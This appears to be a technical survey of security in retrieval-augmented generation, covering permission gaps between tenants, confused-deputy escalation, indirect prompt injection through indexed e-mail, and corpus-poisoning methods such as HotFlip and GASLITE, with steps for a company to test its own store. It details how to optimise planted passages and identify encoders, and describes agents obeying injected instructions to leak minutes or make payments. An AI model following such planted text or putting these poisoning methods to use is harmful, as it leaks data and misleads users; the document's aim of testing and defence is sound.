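# Embedding manipulation and privilege escalation across users in retrieval-augmented generation

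## How a retrieval system chooses what the model reads, and whose permission counts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and copies the closest matches into a language model's prompt before the model writes its answer. Companies adopt RAG because a model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data and does not include their internal files. The method has a security weakness because the search ranks passages by similarity of meaning, so it can retrieve passages that the person asking is not allowed to read.

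People can exploit retrieval by writing text that ranks high for the queries they choose. Retrieved text can also give one user information or powers that belong to another. OWASP, a software-security foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers leaks between groups that share a database, the reconstruction of text from stored vectors, and poisoned documents. The 2026 edition keeps the category, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

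### One question, from document to answer

For example, a company might rent an assistant from a software supplier that keeps several customers' documents in one database. The assistant indexes the company's shared folders and incoming email, and it can send messages and enter payments for the person using it.

Before anyone can ask a question, the supplier's software indexes the documents. It cuts each one into chunks, passages stored and retrieved as single units. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts lie close together. The software stores these vectors in a vector database. When an employee types a question, the retriever embeds it with the same encoder, compares the result with the stored vectors and returns the k closest chunks, called the top-k. The software then assembles a prompt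 from fixed instructions, the retrieved chunks and the question. The model receives the prompt as one run of text and writes the answer.

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides this process into indexing, retrieval and generation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six stages, one of which is prompt assembly. The finer division is useful for finding faults, because assembly is the last point at which ordinary software can keep a passage from the model.

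The comparison of vectors is simple arithmetic. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their direction counts:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If the software scales every vector to length 1, the denominator is 1 and the dot product equals the cosine. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a small system that uses the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to turn questions and passages into vectors of 384 numbers. Each vector is scaled to length 1, and FAISS, a library for similarity search, ranks the passages by their dot product with the question.

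An example with three-dimensional vectors shows what can go wrong. Suppose a contractor at the company asks how much notice staff get before an office closes, and the encoder maps the question to q1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The store holds three chunks, whose vectors are chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Chunk | Vector | Dot product with q1 | Score | May the contractor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff handbook | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 | Yes |
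| B: restricted board minutes | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 + 0 + 0 | 0.80 | No |
| C: canteen menu | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | Yes |

With k = 2, the retriever returns the handbook and the minutes, and both go into the prompt. If the minutes record a plan to close the Leeds office in March, the contractor may well learn of it from the answer. This can happen without any attack on the system. The contractor asked an honest question, and the retriever correctly ranked the minutes as the second most relevant text in the store.

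*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), a Red Hat paper on RAG for organisations that share infrastructure, proposes a design that assumes the model may leak anything in its context. The system therefore has to decide who may read what before it builds the prompt, rather than rely on the model to leave the minutes out of its answer.

### The condition that similarity leaves out

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, in practice a person, role or service. A permission is one particular form of access, so reading a file and writing to it are separate permissions. An access control list names the principals that may use an object. The list for the board minutes would contain the directors and the company secretary, but not the contractor. The supplier's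 customers are tenants, which are customers or departments whose data shares infrastructure with others but should stay separate.

Arceo and Narsing write the condition for secure retrieval in one line. For a store D, a query q, a user u and a relevance threshold θ, the system should return

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where P is the policy that permits or denies user u access to chunk d.

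With θ at 0.5 in the example, a director who asks the contractor's question receives the handbook and the minutes, while the contractor receives only the handbook. The vectors and scores are identical. Only the second half of the condition depends on the user, so improving the first half cannot replace it. A better encoder would, if anything, place the minutes closer to questions about office closures. A stricter threshold also fails. At θ = 0.9 the minutes drop out of the contractor's results, but a slightly different wording of the question could move its vector to (0.96, 0.28, 0). The question would then score 0.96 against the minutes and 0.80 against the handbook, leaving only the minutes above the threshold.

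Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap, and they find it in keyword, vector and hybrid search. The software does not close the gap by default. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that a library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or control who may add one, and leaves both to the surrounding system. Without a permission check, leakage can be the normal outcome. Arceo and Narsing found that 98–100% of queries aimed at another tenant's data returned some of it, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports forbidden items in 82% of the contexts that an unrestricted search assembled.

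The permission half of the condition works only if the system knows who u is and who may read d. Arceo and Narsing assume it knows both. In their design, the login service assigns each user to the correct tenant, and every chunk inherits an ownership label at indexing that nobody can change afterwards. Someone securing a real system has to verify these assumptions. If the software drops the label when it splits the board minutes into chunks, the system can't apply the policy to those chunks.

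Even a perfect permission check determines only who may retrieve what. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protective measures for RAG, notes that finding zero unauthorised retrieval in an evaluation does not show what happens when the user does have access.

### Writing towards a vector

Someone who wants to influence the ranking can work on either side of the comparison, the document or the query.

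On the document side, the attacker plants a passage whose embedding lies near those of questions other people will ask. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning. A passage at exactly (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 1.00 against the contractor's question, the highest possible cosine, and with k = 2 the prompt would include both that passage and the handbook. Two such passages would displace the handbook, leaving the model with only the attacker's text to answer from.

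This attacker needs a way to add text to the store but never has to query the assistant. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats insert-only access as the realistic case. With this access, the attacker cannot read or delete what the store holds but can add to it, for instance by editing a public web page from which the system collects its documents. *MIRAGE* (2025) assumes a more limited attacker, who can add only one document and knows nothing about the store, the retriever, the model or the questions users ask.

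On the query side, the attacker writes questions whose embeddings lie near private documents and collects what comes back in the answers. The reworded question about office closures, which moved the minutes from second place to first, is a small example. An extraction attack uses a series of queries to make the system reveal as much of its private store as possible. The attacker must be able to ask questions and read the answers, but doesn't need write access. *SNAPRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who does not know the target's encoder, its language model, or the size and subject of its store. That attacker runs a different encoder on a local machine and alters the queries token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), without using another language model.

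*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the same distinction, between leakage caused by someone who can only query and poisoning by someone who can write to the database. Most research has been on attacks through documents. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 begin with poisoned content and 16 with attempts to extract or infer private content. These counts don't show how often either attack happens in practice.

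A correct check on read permissions stops crafted questions from returning documents the asker isn't allowed to read, though an employee can still use such questions to copy in bulk the documents they are allowed to read. The check doesn't protect against a passage that an insider plants in a shared folder, because everyone may read the passage and the attacker wants them to. That attack depends on permission to write, which the example company has in effect given to anyone who can send it an e-mail.

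### Reading and acting with someone else's authority

Privilege escalation means obtaining information or causing an action that one's permissions do not allow. In RAG it often happens through a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had a licence to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the billing information was lost. The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone added the licence. Hardy attributed the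 fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, with no way to keep them apart.

The company's assistant is in a similar position, because it searches through a service account that can read every document in the index but answers questions from people who aren't allowed to read them all. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this situation as one in which the user who began the task has no right to the resource but the agent that carries it out does. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, such as a database or a mail program. In the paper's example, an employee asks to see everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has administrative access to the personnel database. The case of the contractor who received the board minutes fits the same definition, although the contractor never asked for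 anything forbidden.

Unlike escalation by reading, escalation by action requires a system that can do more than answer. Arceo and Narsing warn that tools run with the agent's credentials instead of the user's own authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the payment. The service at the end of the chain can verify who called it, but it cannot tell that the call began with a stranger's e-mail.

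The text in that e-mail is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions placed in content that a model later reads and follows as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine can keep instructions and data apart, so developers can properly fix SQL injection, the comparable attack on databases. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, noting regular reports of such attacks on systems in use. Hardy's compiler was easier to repair because the program could present, for each file, a single access token that both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it. Whether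 anything similar can work inside a language model is an open research question, and David C's pessimism rests on an argument about how the models operate, not a proof.

Both escalations can occur in one incident, and the permission condition may still hold at every step. Suppose an outsider's e-mail contains instructions to find the board minutes and send them to an outside address. If a director's question retrieves that e-mail and the model follows it, the search for the minutes runs with the director's rights, and P(u, d) correctly returns permit. The outsider then receives a document that the policy would not have let them open, because the system checked only the director's permissions and not those of the person who wrote the instructions or received the result. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that the system check the permissions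 of all the users involved before it feeds any content to the model.

### Four positions around the same store

The routes open to a person depend on what they can write, ask and observe. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses similar categories in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It uses "query access" for the ability to submit questions and "resource control" for the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read at run time.

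Keeping the name of the encoder secret is weak protection. *TriShieldRAG* explains that an attacker who has the encoder can calculate which changes of wording move a text towards its target. But *Retrieved But Not Reliable* cites work in which the attacker does this on a substitute encoder and then transfers the text to the real system.

The database operator is a special case because they can reach the stored data without using the assistant. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that a centralised service may expose queries and retrieved contexts to its provider. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) adds that embeddings can be observed by storage providers who run the service honestly but look at what they store, and by anyone who breaks into the database. Storing only the vectors and keeping the text elsewhere protects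 the text less than it seems to, because some of it can be reconstructed from the vectors. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used vectors from text-embedding-3-small, a commercial encoder, to reconstruct 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. They tested one configuration of one attack on texts of only 60 to 80 characters, so these results do not establish how much of a full page of minutes an operator could reconstruct, but they are reason enough to guard the vectors as carefully as the text.

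An operator may also be able to change what the model reads. *In RAG We Trust?* studies an attacker who rewrites passages after retrieval, for example in a compromised cache or by editing the document store in place. Arceo and Narsing exclude insiders with infrastructure access from their guarantees. Any similar design must do the same, because a check on the server can't stop people who can bypass the server.

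The table below assumes that the example company's assistant ranks by similarity alone and checks no permissions. Correctly checking read permissions would close the search routes in the other tenant's row and stop the employee from reaching restricted documents, but would not change the rows for the outside sender and the operator.

| Position | Can write | Can ask | Can observe | Open manipulation or escalation |
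|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside e-mail sender | Messages that the assistant indexes | Nothing | Only what the assistant sends out | Planted passages. Through indirect prompt injection, actions with the reader's authority, including the dispatch of documents that the reader may open |
| Ordinary employee | Documents in shared folders | Any question | The answers | Planted passages for colleagues' questions, and crafted questions that reach restricted documents. Escalation by reading, and by action through a colleague's session |
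| Other tenant | Documents in its own part of the shared database | Questions through its own assistant | Its own answers | Crafted questions that retrieve the company's chunks, and planted passages that the company's questions retrieve. Escalation by reading, and by action if the company's assistant follows planted instructions |
| Database operator | Stored text, vectors and permission labels | Direct searches of the database, without the assistant | Stored vectors, and any text or queries that pass through the database | Escalation by reading, directly or by reconstructing text from vectors. Planted or altered passages, and through them escalation by action |

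## Testing whether planted text can capture other people's questions

The outside e-mail sender can add text to the example company's store but never sees a question or an answer. Such a person can do harm only if a planted passage reaches the prompt when somebody else asks a question. A company can measure how often this happens on a copy of its own index. Research on corpus poisoning provides attacks to run and a way to score them, but the published success rates range from 0% to 100% and mean little without the test conditions.

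### One passage for several questions

Attackers seldom know the exact wording of a question, so they need a passage that scores well with a whole set of likely questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, stated this as an optimisation problem. Given a sample Q of questions, find the passage a that maximises the mean similarity

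(1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(a), summed over all q in Q

where E gives the embedding of a text and |Q| is the number of questions. The average of several dot products equals the dot product with the average. The whole set of questions therefore collapses into a single target, the mean of their vectors, or centroid. If every vector has length 1, the best E(a) points in the same direction as the centroid.

Suppose a colleague of the contractor also asks about notice before an office closes, but words the question differently, and the encoder maps it to q2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The mean of q1 and q2 is (0.7, 0.7, 0), which becomes (0.707, 0.707, 0) when scaled to length 1.

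| Chunk | Score with q1 | Score with q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A: staff handbook | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| B: restricted board minutes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C: canteen menu | 0 | 0 |

With k = 2, the planted passage ranks first for q1 and second for q2, pushing the board minutes out of the top two both times. The contractor no longer sees the minutes, but the model's context now includes an outsider's text alongside the handbook.

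These two questions lie close together, which makes the attack easy. The best average score that one passage can reach equals the length of the centroid, which gets shorter as the questions spread out. For two questions at right angles, the best average is 0.71. For a hundred questions all at right angles to each other, it is 0.10. Almost any ordinary passage on the right subject would score higher than that, so one planted passage can cover a topic but not everything people ask.

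The usual remedy is to plant several passages. Zhong and colleagues grouped the sample questions with k-means clustering, which gathers vectors around a chosen number of centroids, and wrote one passage for each group. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, showed that finding the best set of passages is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. They compared several ways of dividing the questions, and k-means usually made the best use of a given number of passages.

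### From a vector to words

Computing the centroid is easy, but finding words whose embedding lies near it is hard, because an encoder turns text into vectors and has no direct way to turn them back into text. Words also can't be adjusted by small amounts, as coordinates can. An encoder built on BERT, a widely used language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so a 50-token passage has about 10²²⁴ possible forms. Even trying every one-token change to a single draft would take about 1.5 million runs of the encoder.

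HotFlip, a technique that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 for fooling text classifiers, shortens this search with calculus. The encoder's first step is to replace each token t with a vector e_t. The similarity score varies smoothly with these vectors even though the tokens themselves are discrete. The gradient of the score with respect to e_t, written ∇, is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Swapping token t for another token t′ moves the input by e_t′ − e_t, and a first-order (straight-line) approximation estimates the effect:

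gain ≈ (e_t′ − e_t) · ∇

The e_t term is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates requires only e_t′ · ∇. One backward pass produces the gradient, and one matrix multiplication scores the entire vocabulary.

In a simplified example, token vectors have only two numbers, the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), and the current token is at (0.5, 0.5). A candidate at (1.0, 0.2) has an estimated gain of 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13. A candidate at (0.4, 1.0) has an estimated loss of 0.07, so the search ignores it. The straight-line estimate is accurate for small steps, but replacing a token is a large step, so the attacker has to check the estimate before relying on it.

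*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) describes the full loop. The program starts with a random passage from the corpus and picks a random position in it. It uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, then tries each one in that position, runs the encoder, and computes the true mean similarity. If the best replacement scores higher than the current text, the program keeps it. It then picks another position and repeats the process, for up to 5,000 rounds. The result is usually a string of unrelated words, which a human reader would notice at once and software can often detect.

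The original program computed a separate gradient for each question in a batch and took about four hours per passage on a GPU. Li and colleagues used the centroid instead, which relies on the same identity as above, and cut the time to 15 minutes.

### Broad sets of questions

Zhong and colleagues ran their attack on two public collections. Natural Questions matches questions with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO matches real web searches with 8.8 million passages. They optimised 50-token passages on the training questions, added them to the corpus, and counted the test questions for which at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20. The attacker never saw the test questions. Two years later, Li and colleagues reran the same code and compared it with their faster version.

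The table shows the results on Natural Questions as percentages of test questions. Contriever was trained on text without labelled questions and answers, and Contriever-ms is the same encoder after further training on MS MARCO. ANCE and the two DPR encoders were trained on labelled pairs.

| Encoder | 1 passage, Zhong and colleagues | 50 passages, Zhong and colleagues | 50 passages, same code run by Li and colleagues | 50 passages, faster version |
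|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

The main result holds up, and so does the very large gap between encoders. Contriever is an outlier, and many later attack papers targeted it, so their figures probably overstate the danger to systems that use other encoders. Those encoders are still not safe. With 500 planted passages, under 0.02% of the corpus, Zhong and colleagues reached at least half of the test questions on every encoder in the table.

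Li and colleagues could not reproduce one figure from the 2023 paper. For a single passage against Contriever-ms, the paper reports 0.5%, but they measured 48.4% with the same code. They suspect a typing error in the original and had received no reply to their query. Results from their faster version also varied widely between random starts. With one passage against Contriever, it averaged 73.1% over five starts, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points. A single run of such a test with one passage may therefore give a number that is far off.

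The passages in the table contain no message. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest, the success rate against Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The slogan was unrelated to most of the questions, so the remaining tokens had to offset its effect on the passage's embedding.

They also tried the attack on BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by shared keywords instead of vectors. Fifty passages had no effect. This somewhat supports combining keyword and vector search, but the test concerned broad groups of questions. A passage that repeats one known question word for word would match that question's keywords very well.

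### Questions on one topic

An attacker with a specific goal usually targets questions on a particular topic. Someone who wants to redirect the example company's supplier payments only needs to reach questions about bank details. Ben-Tov and Sharif built their attack, GASLITE, around this case and compared three levels of attacker knowledge: the exact question, only the topic, or almost nothing about what people will ask.

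GASLITE uses the HotFlip scheme with three changes. It replaces tokens at several positions in each round. It averages the gradient over many slightly altered versions of the text, which makes the straight-line estimate more reliable. It also discards drafts whose tokens would change after submission, since the attacker submits text and the encoder's software may split it into different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this mismatch was the main reason the 2023 method often did worse in their tests than pasting the question into the passage. Removing any one of the three changes reduced the attack's success by 5–16%.

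They tested nine encoders on MS MARCO. Each planted passage opened with a fixed harmful statement, followed by 100 optimised tokens.

- With the exact question known, one passage took first place every time, for all 50 sampled questions and all nine encoders.
- With only the topic known, the attacker optimised on half of the questions about it, and the other half served as the test. Ten passages among 8.8 million reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen questions, averaged over eight topics, on six of the nine encoders.
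- With almost nothing known, the attacker had 25,000 varied questions as a sample. A hundred passages reached the top 10 for only 5–20% of unseen questions on most encoders.

The shrinking centroid predicts the drop from the narrow topic to the broad sample. A company's average over all questions can therefore be low even when one topic is highly vulnerable.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also investigated why some encoders are easier to attack than others. Encoders that rank by the raw dot product were easier to attack than those that use cosine similarity. With a raw dot product, doubling the length of a planted vector doubles every positive score it has. Li and colleagues found that their own planted passages had longer vectors than ordinary ones. Against Contriever, the planted vectors had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. Against Dragon+, which is harder to attack,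 the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. Among encoders that use cosine similarity, the easier targets were those that give unrelated texts fairly similar vectors. When all texts lie in one region of the space, a single passage can be near many questions. Both explanations rest on correlations across a handful of models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave testing for causes to later work.

### Readable text, and text written without any questions

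Strings of unrelated words are likely to be removed, so some researchers have tried to write planted passages that look normal. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) builds the passage from left to right instead of altering a finished draft. A language model proposes likely next tokens for each of several partial texts, and the program scores every extended text and keeps only the best few, which is called beam search. The score adds the text's average cosine similarity with the target questions to a measure of readability. To measure readability, the program asks a language model whether the text is readable and compares the weights it gives to "yes" and "no". In the paper's experiments, the same model also proposes the tokens.

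The program needs no gradients because it only compares scores, and it takes under two minutes per passage on one graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues then tested a filter that uses a language model to rate readability. When the filter was strict enough to catch 80% of their retrieval passages, it also rejected 63.3% of legitimate documents, so a defender cannot assume that planted text will look like nonsense.

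Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, drop the assumption that the attacker has sample questions. They begin with an existing document that ranks well and produce a different text with almost the same embedding. They first train a network that converts the encoder's vectors for individual tokens back into tokens, which it does with about 99% accuracy. A second, small network then shifts the vectors of the chosen document. Its training objective is

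loss = (squared distance from the original vectors) − min(difference in tokens, 5)

so the shifted vectors stay close to the original while the words they decode into change. The cap of 5 stops the second term from overwhelming the first.

These passages reached the top 10 for 43.4% of the TREC DL 19 web-search questions when tested against the SimLM encoder, compared with 68.2% for HotFlip. The two methods did about equally well at reaching the top 50. Each new passage took 120 seconds to produce, compared with 512 for HotFlip. Their perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict, was 189, against 6,033 for HotFlip, though they are still meaningless to a person. Li, Lupart and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to fill the results with useless text. Their 43.4% also isn't comparable with GASLITE's results for unseen questions, because each passage imitated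 the document that already ranked first for the question being tested.

In their reproduction of HotFlip, Li and colleagues tried a simpler way to attack without using any questions. They clustered the documents and aimed planted passages at the centre of each cluster. Planted passages amounting to 0.01% of two small collections reached the top 20 results for over 80% of questions on Contriever and Contriever-ms, but had little effect on DPR and Dragon+.

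### What the attacker must know about the encoder

Most of the results so far assume white-box access, where the attacker has the encoder's weights and can compute gradients. Many systems meet this assumption because they run encoders that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that one small encoder, MiniLM-L6, had over 300 million downloads by February 2025. OpenWebUI, a popular program for chatting with one's own documents, uses a MiniLM encoder by default.

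An attacker without the target system's encoder might use a substitute, as in work cited by *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, but text made with HotFlip rarely transfers to another encoder. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% even between similar encoders such as Contriever and Contriever-ms, and no success between different families. Li and colleagues tested every pairing of seven encoders and found a success rate of 0.0% in most cases.

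Li, Lupart and colleagues report better transfer from SimLM to four other ranking models, higher than HotFlip's on most of their datasets. But their measure is lenient, because it counts a success whenever the planted passage outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document, and questions in TREC DL 19 have about 95 relevant documents on average. By that measure, passages made by adding random noise succeeded 73.5% of the time against SimLM itself, but they reached the top 10 for only 2.3% of questions. A system that passes three or five chunks to its model would rarely have included them. The evidence that attacks transfer well enough to reach the top few results, which matter most to RAG, therefore remains weak.

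A stronger result concerns encoders that customers can use only through a supplier's API, which accepts text and returns a vector. In *TROPT*, a software framework for this kind of text optimisation published in June, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) attacked two encoders using the same questions about Harry Potter. They used 61 questions to write ten passages, then tested them on 62 others in a corpus of about 8 million passages. They used GASLITE against the open encoder E5. They had no gradients for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so they used random search, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the similarity. Andriushchenko and colleagues had developed that search to make language models produce forbidden answers.

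The planted passages reached the top 10 for 72–76% of the unseen questions across the two encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif believe this is the most successful attack of its kind tested on a proprietary encoder. The test covered a single topic, and with only 62 questions the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The result is still enough to show that renting a commercial encoder does not protect a company, since an attacker can rent the same one.

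The attacker first has to know which encoder the system uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, July 2026) shows how to identify it from the chunks that a system displays as its sources. The attacker needs a copy of the documents and a list of candidate encoders, and builds a small retriever with each candidate. The attacker then puts the same question to the real system and to every retriever, and computes the Jaccard index for each candidate, which is the number of chunks that appear in both results divided by the number that appear in either. If the real system returns chunks 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 1, 2 and 4, the index is 2/4. The right encoder should always score 1, so any lower score rules a candidate out. The attacker doesn't need to know the order of the chunks or their similarity scores.

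Of 7,433 machine-written questions, 1,249 could each tell all 13 open encoders apart with three chunks per answer, and 4,547 could with five. A few random questions were usually enough. Strings of random letters also worked, because different encoders place meaningless text near different documents. When Raelijohn and colleagues sent such strings to AnythingLLM, a ready-made RAG application, the language model generally refused to answer, but the application still returned the retrieved chunks.

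Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results, didn't prevent identification. With three chunks it even increased the number of useful questions, to 1,860. Requiring a minimum similarity of 0.6 cut the number to 194 and stopped the random strings from working, but it hurt retrieval with some encoders. The share of relevant passages found in the first thousand results didn't fall for one large E5 model, but it fell from 97% to 82% for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Hiding the chunks from users blocks this form of the attack, but it also prevents honest users from checking where an answer came from.

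The method fits public help sites and search tools built on published documents. It fits the example company much less well, because the outside e-mail sender can't ask the assistant anything and has no copy of the private store to compare with. The sender would have to guess the encoder, perhaps from the supplier's documentation or the default settings of common software.

### Retrieved text and changed answers

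Getting a planted passage into the top k doesn't by itself change the answer a user reads. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), which attacks one question at a time, separates two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the passage is among the chunks retrieved for the target question. The generation condition is that the model produces the attacker's chosen answer when the passage is in its context. Zhang and colleagues make the same division for whole classes of questions. They point out that the generation condition is harder to control in RAG than in a direct attack on a model, because the prompt also contains documents the attacker didn't write.

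Ben-Tov and Sharif measured both conditions in OpenWebUI. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books and scattered ten planted passages through the first one, each containing a hostile description of the hero. They had written the passages earlier, using web searches from MS MARCO, and didn't adapt them to this system. OpenWebUI split the books using its own chunking method, which often joined part of a planted passage to ordinary text. It then gave the model, GPT-4o-mini, three chunks per question.

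| What the store contained | Questions with a planted chunk in the top 3 | Answers hostile to the hero |
|---|---|---|
| The books and the hostile description alone | 5% | 0% |
| The books and the optimised passages | 65% | 35% |

There were 20 questions, so the second row means 13 retrievals and 7 changed answers. In roughly half the cases where the planted text reached the model, the answer stayed neutral or positive. A company that measures only retrieval would overestimate this harm. The proportion will vary with the model, the message and the other chunks in the prompt, and 20 questions can't establish it for any other system.

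A retrieved passage that fails the generation condition may still do harm by displacing the chunk with the correct answer, as the two planted passages displaced the handbook in the earlier example. Retrieved text may also contain instructions instead of false claims, which requires a separate test of whether the model follows them.

### Running the test on one's own system

The company should measure the share of held-out questions for which at least one planted passage appears in the top k results. Researchers call this the top-k attack success rate, or appeared@k. In the example with q1 and q2, it is 100% for k = 2 but 50% for k = 1, because the handbook ranks above the planted passage on q2. The company should therefore use the k of its live system. A result for the top 20, as in the 2023 experiments, is weak evidence of how an assistant that passes only three chunks to its model would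 perform.

The tester first chooses a few topics on which a wrong answer would be harmful, such as changes to a supplier's bank details or the procedure for resetting a password. For each topic, the tester collects questions from the assistant's logs or has a language model write them, then uses half to guide the attack and the other half to measure it. Scoring the attack on the questions that guided it would show only whether an attacker who knows the exact wording can succeed, and Ben-Tov and Sharif already found that such an attacker can succeed on all nine encoders they tested.

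The planted passages should carry a harmless but recognisable message and enter a copy of the store through the same route as real documents, so that the normal software cuts them into chunks. As controls, the tester should plant the message alone and, separately, the message with a few sample questions added, which takes no technical skill. When Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted an invented phone brand among 8 million passages, ten copies of the plain advertisement never reached the top 10, while ten optimised versions reached it for 76.2% of unseen questions. If the plain message succeeds in a company's own test, the store probably has little honest material on that topic, and adding some may help more than any technical defence.

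The test should also use a strong attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisation methods under equal computing budgets. HotFlip came last by a clear margin against a language model, and the ranking was much the same when they planted passages against four encoders. Withstanding HotFlip is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is secure. Running the attack from several random starts for each topic will show how much of the result is due to chance.

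A company without the resources to run the optimisation can instead compute the centroids of the clustered questions and insert those vectors directly into the test index, with no text behind them. Ben-Tov and Sharif used this method to simulate a perfect attack, and on every encoder GASLITE's real text achieved most of what the bare vectors did. Real text could still exceed this estimate, because the centroid maximises average similarity rather than the number of questions captured, and because with a raw dot product a real passage may have a much longer vector than the centroid. For encoders that use cosine similarity, the method gives a quick first indication of which topics are exposed.

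The results belong in a table with one row per topic and one column per number of planted passages, such as one, five, ten and a hundred. A single average would hide which topics are exposed and how much planting more passages helps the attacker. Against ANCE, Zhong and colleagues raised their success rate from 1.0% with one passage to 34.3% with fifty. Which column applies to the example company depends on how many messages one stranger can get into the index before anybody notices. Unless the company has set a limit, sending a hundred e-mails takes hardly more effort than sending ten.

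## Screening the document store for planted passages

A stranger can plant passages in the example company's index because the supplier's software indexes every incoming e-mail. The company can restrict whose text enters the store, check text at indexing, change how the retriever ranks it, or check the results before they go into the prompt. The technical checks look for a trait that separates planted text from honest text. An attacker who knows the trait can often write text without it, though this usually weakens the attack somewhat.

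### Who may write to the store

In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of 152 papers, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call access control, including control over who can write, the most fundamental line of defence. They describe a design, based on Salesforce's standards, that gives each role explicit rights to read and write particular documents and fields. The example company could apply this by letting only the finance department add documents that the assistant uses for questions about bank details. The assistant could then not retrieve a planted e-mail for those questions, however well its author had optimised it.

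Under this restriction, the assistant could no longer use correspondence to answer such questions, even when a supplier really has changed banks. The restriction also doesn't stop an authorised employee, or somebody who has taken over that employee's account, from planting a passage. A milder option is to include the authority of a document's source in its retrieval score, a method that *Retrieved But Not Reliable* calls RAGRank. The company could also limit how many messages from one sender enter the index, although an attacker can open more addresses.

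### Improbable wording and unusual vectors

Perplexity is the best-known signal for checking text at indexing. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ) )

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, gives typical values of 20–40 for web text and 50–80 for technical documentation. HotFlip passages often score in the thousands.

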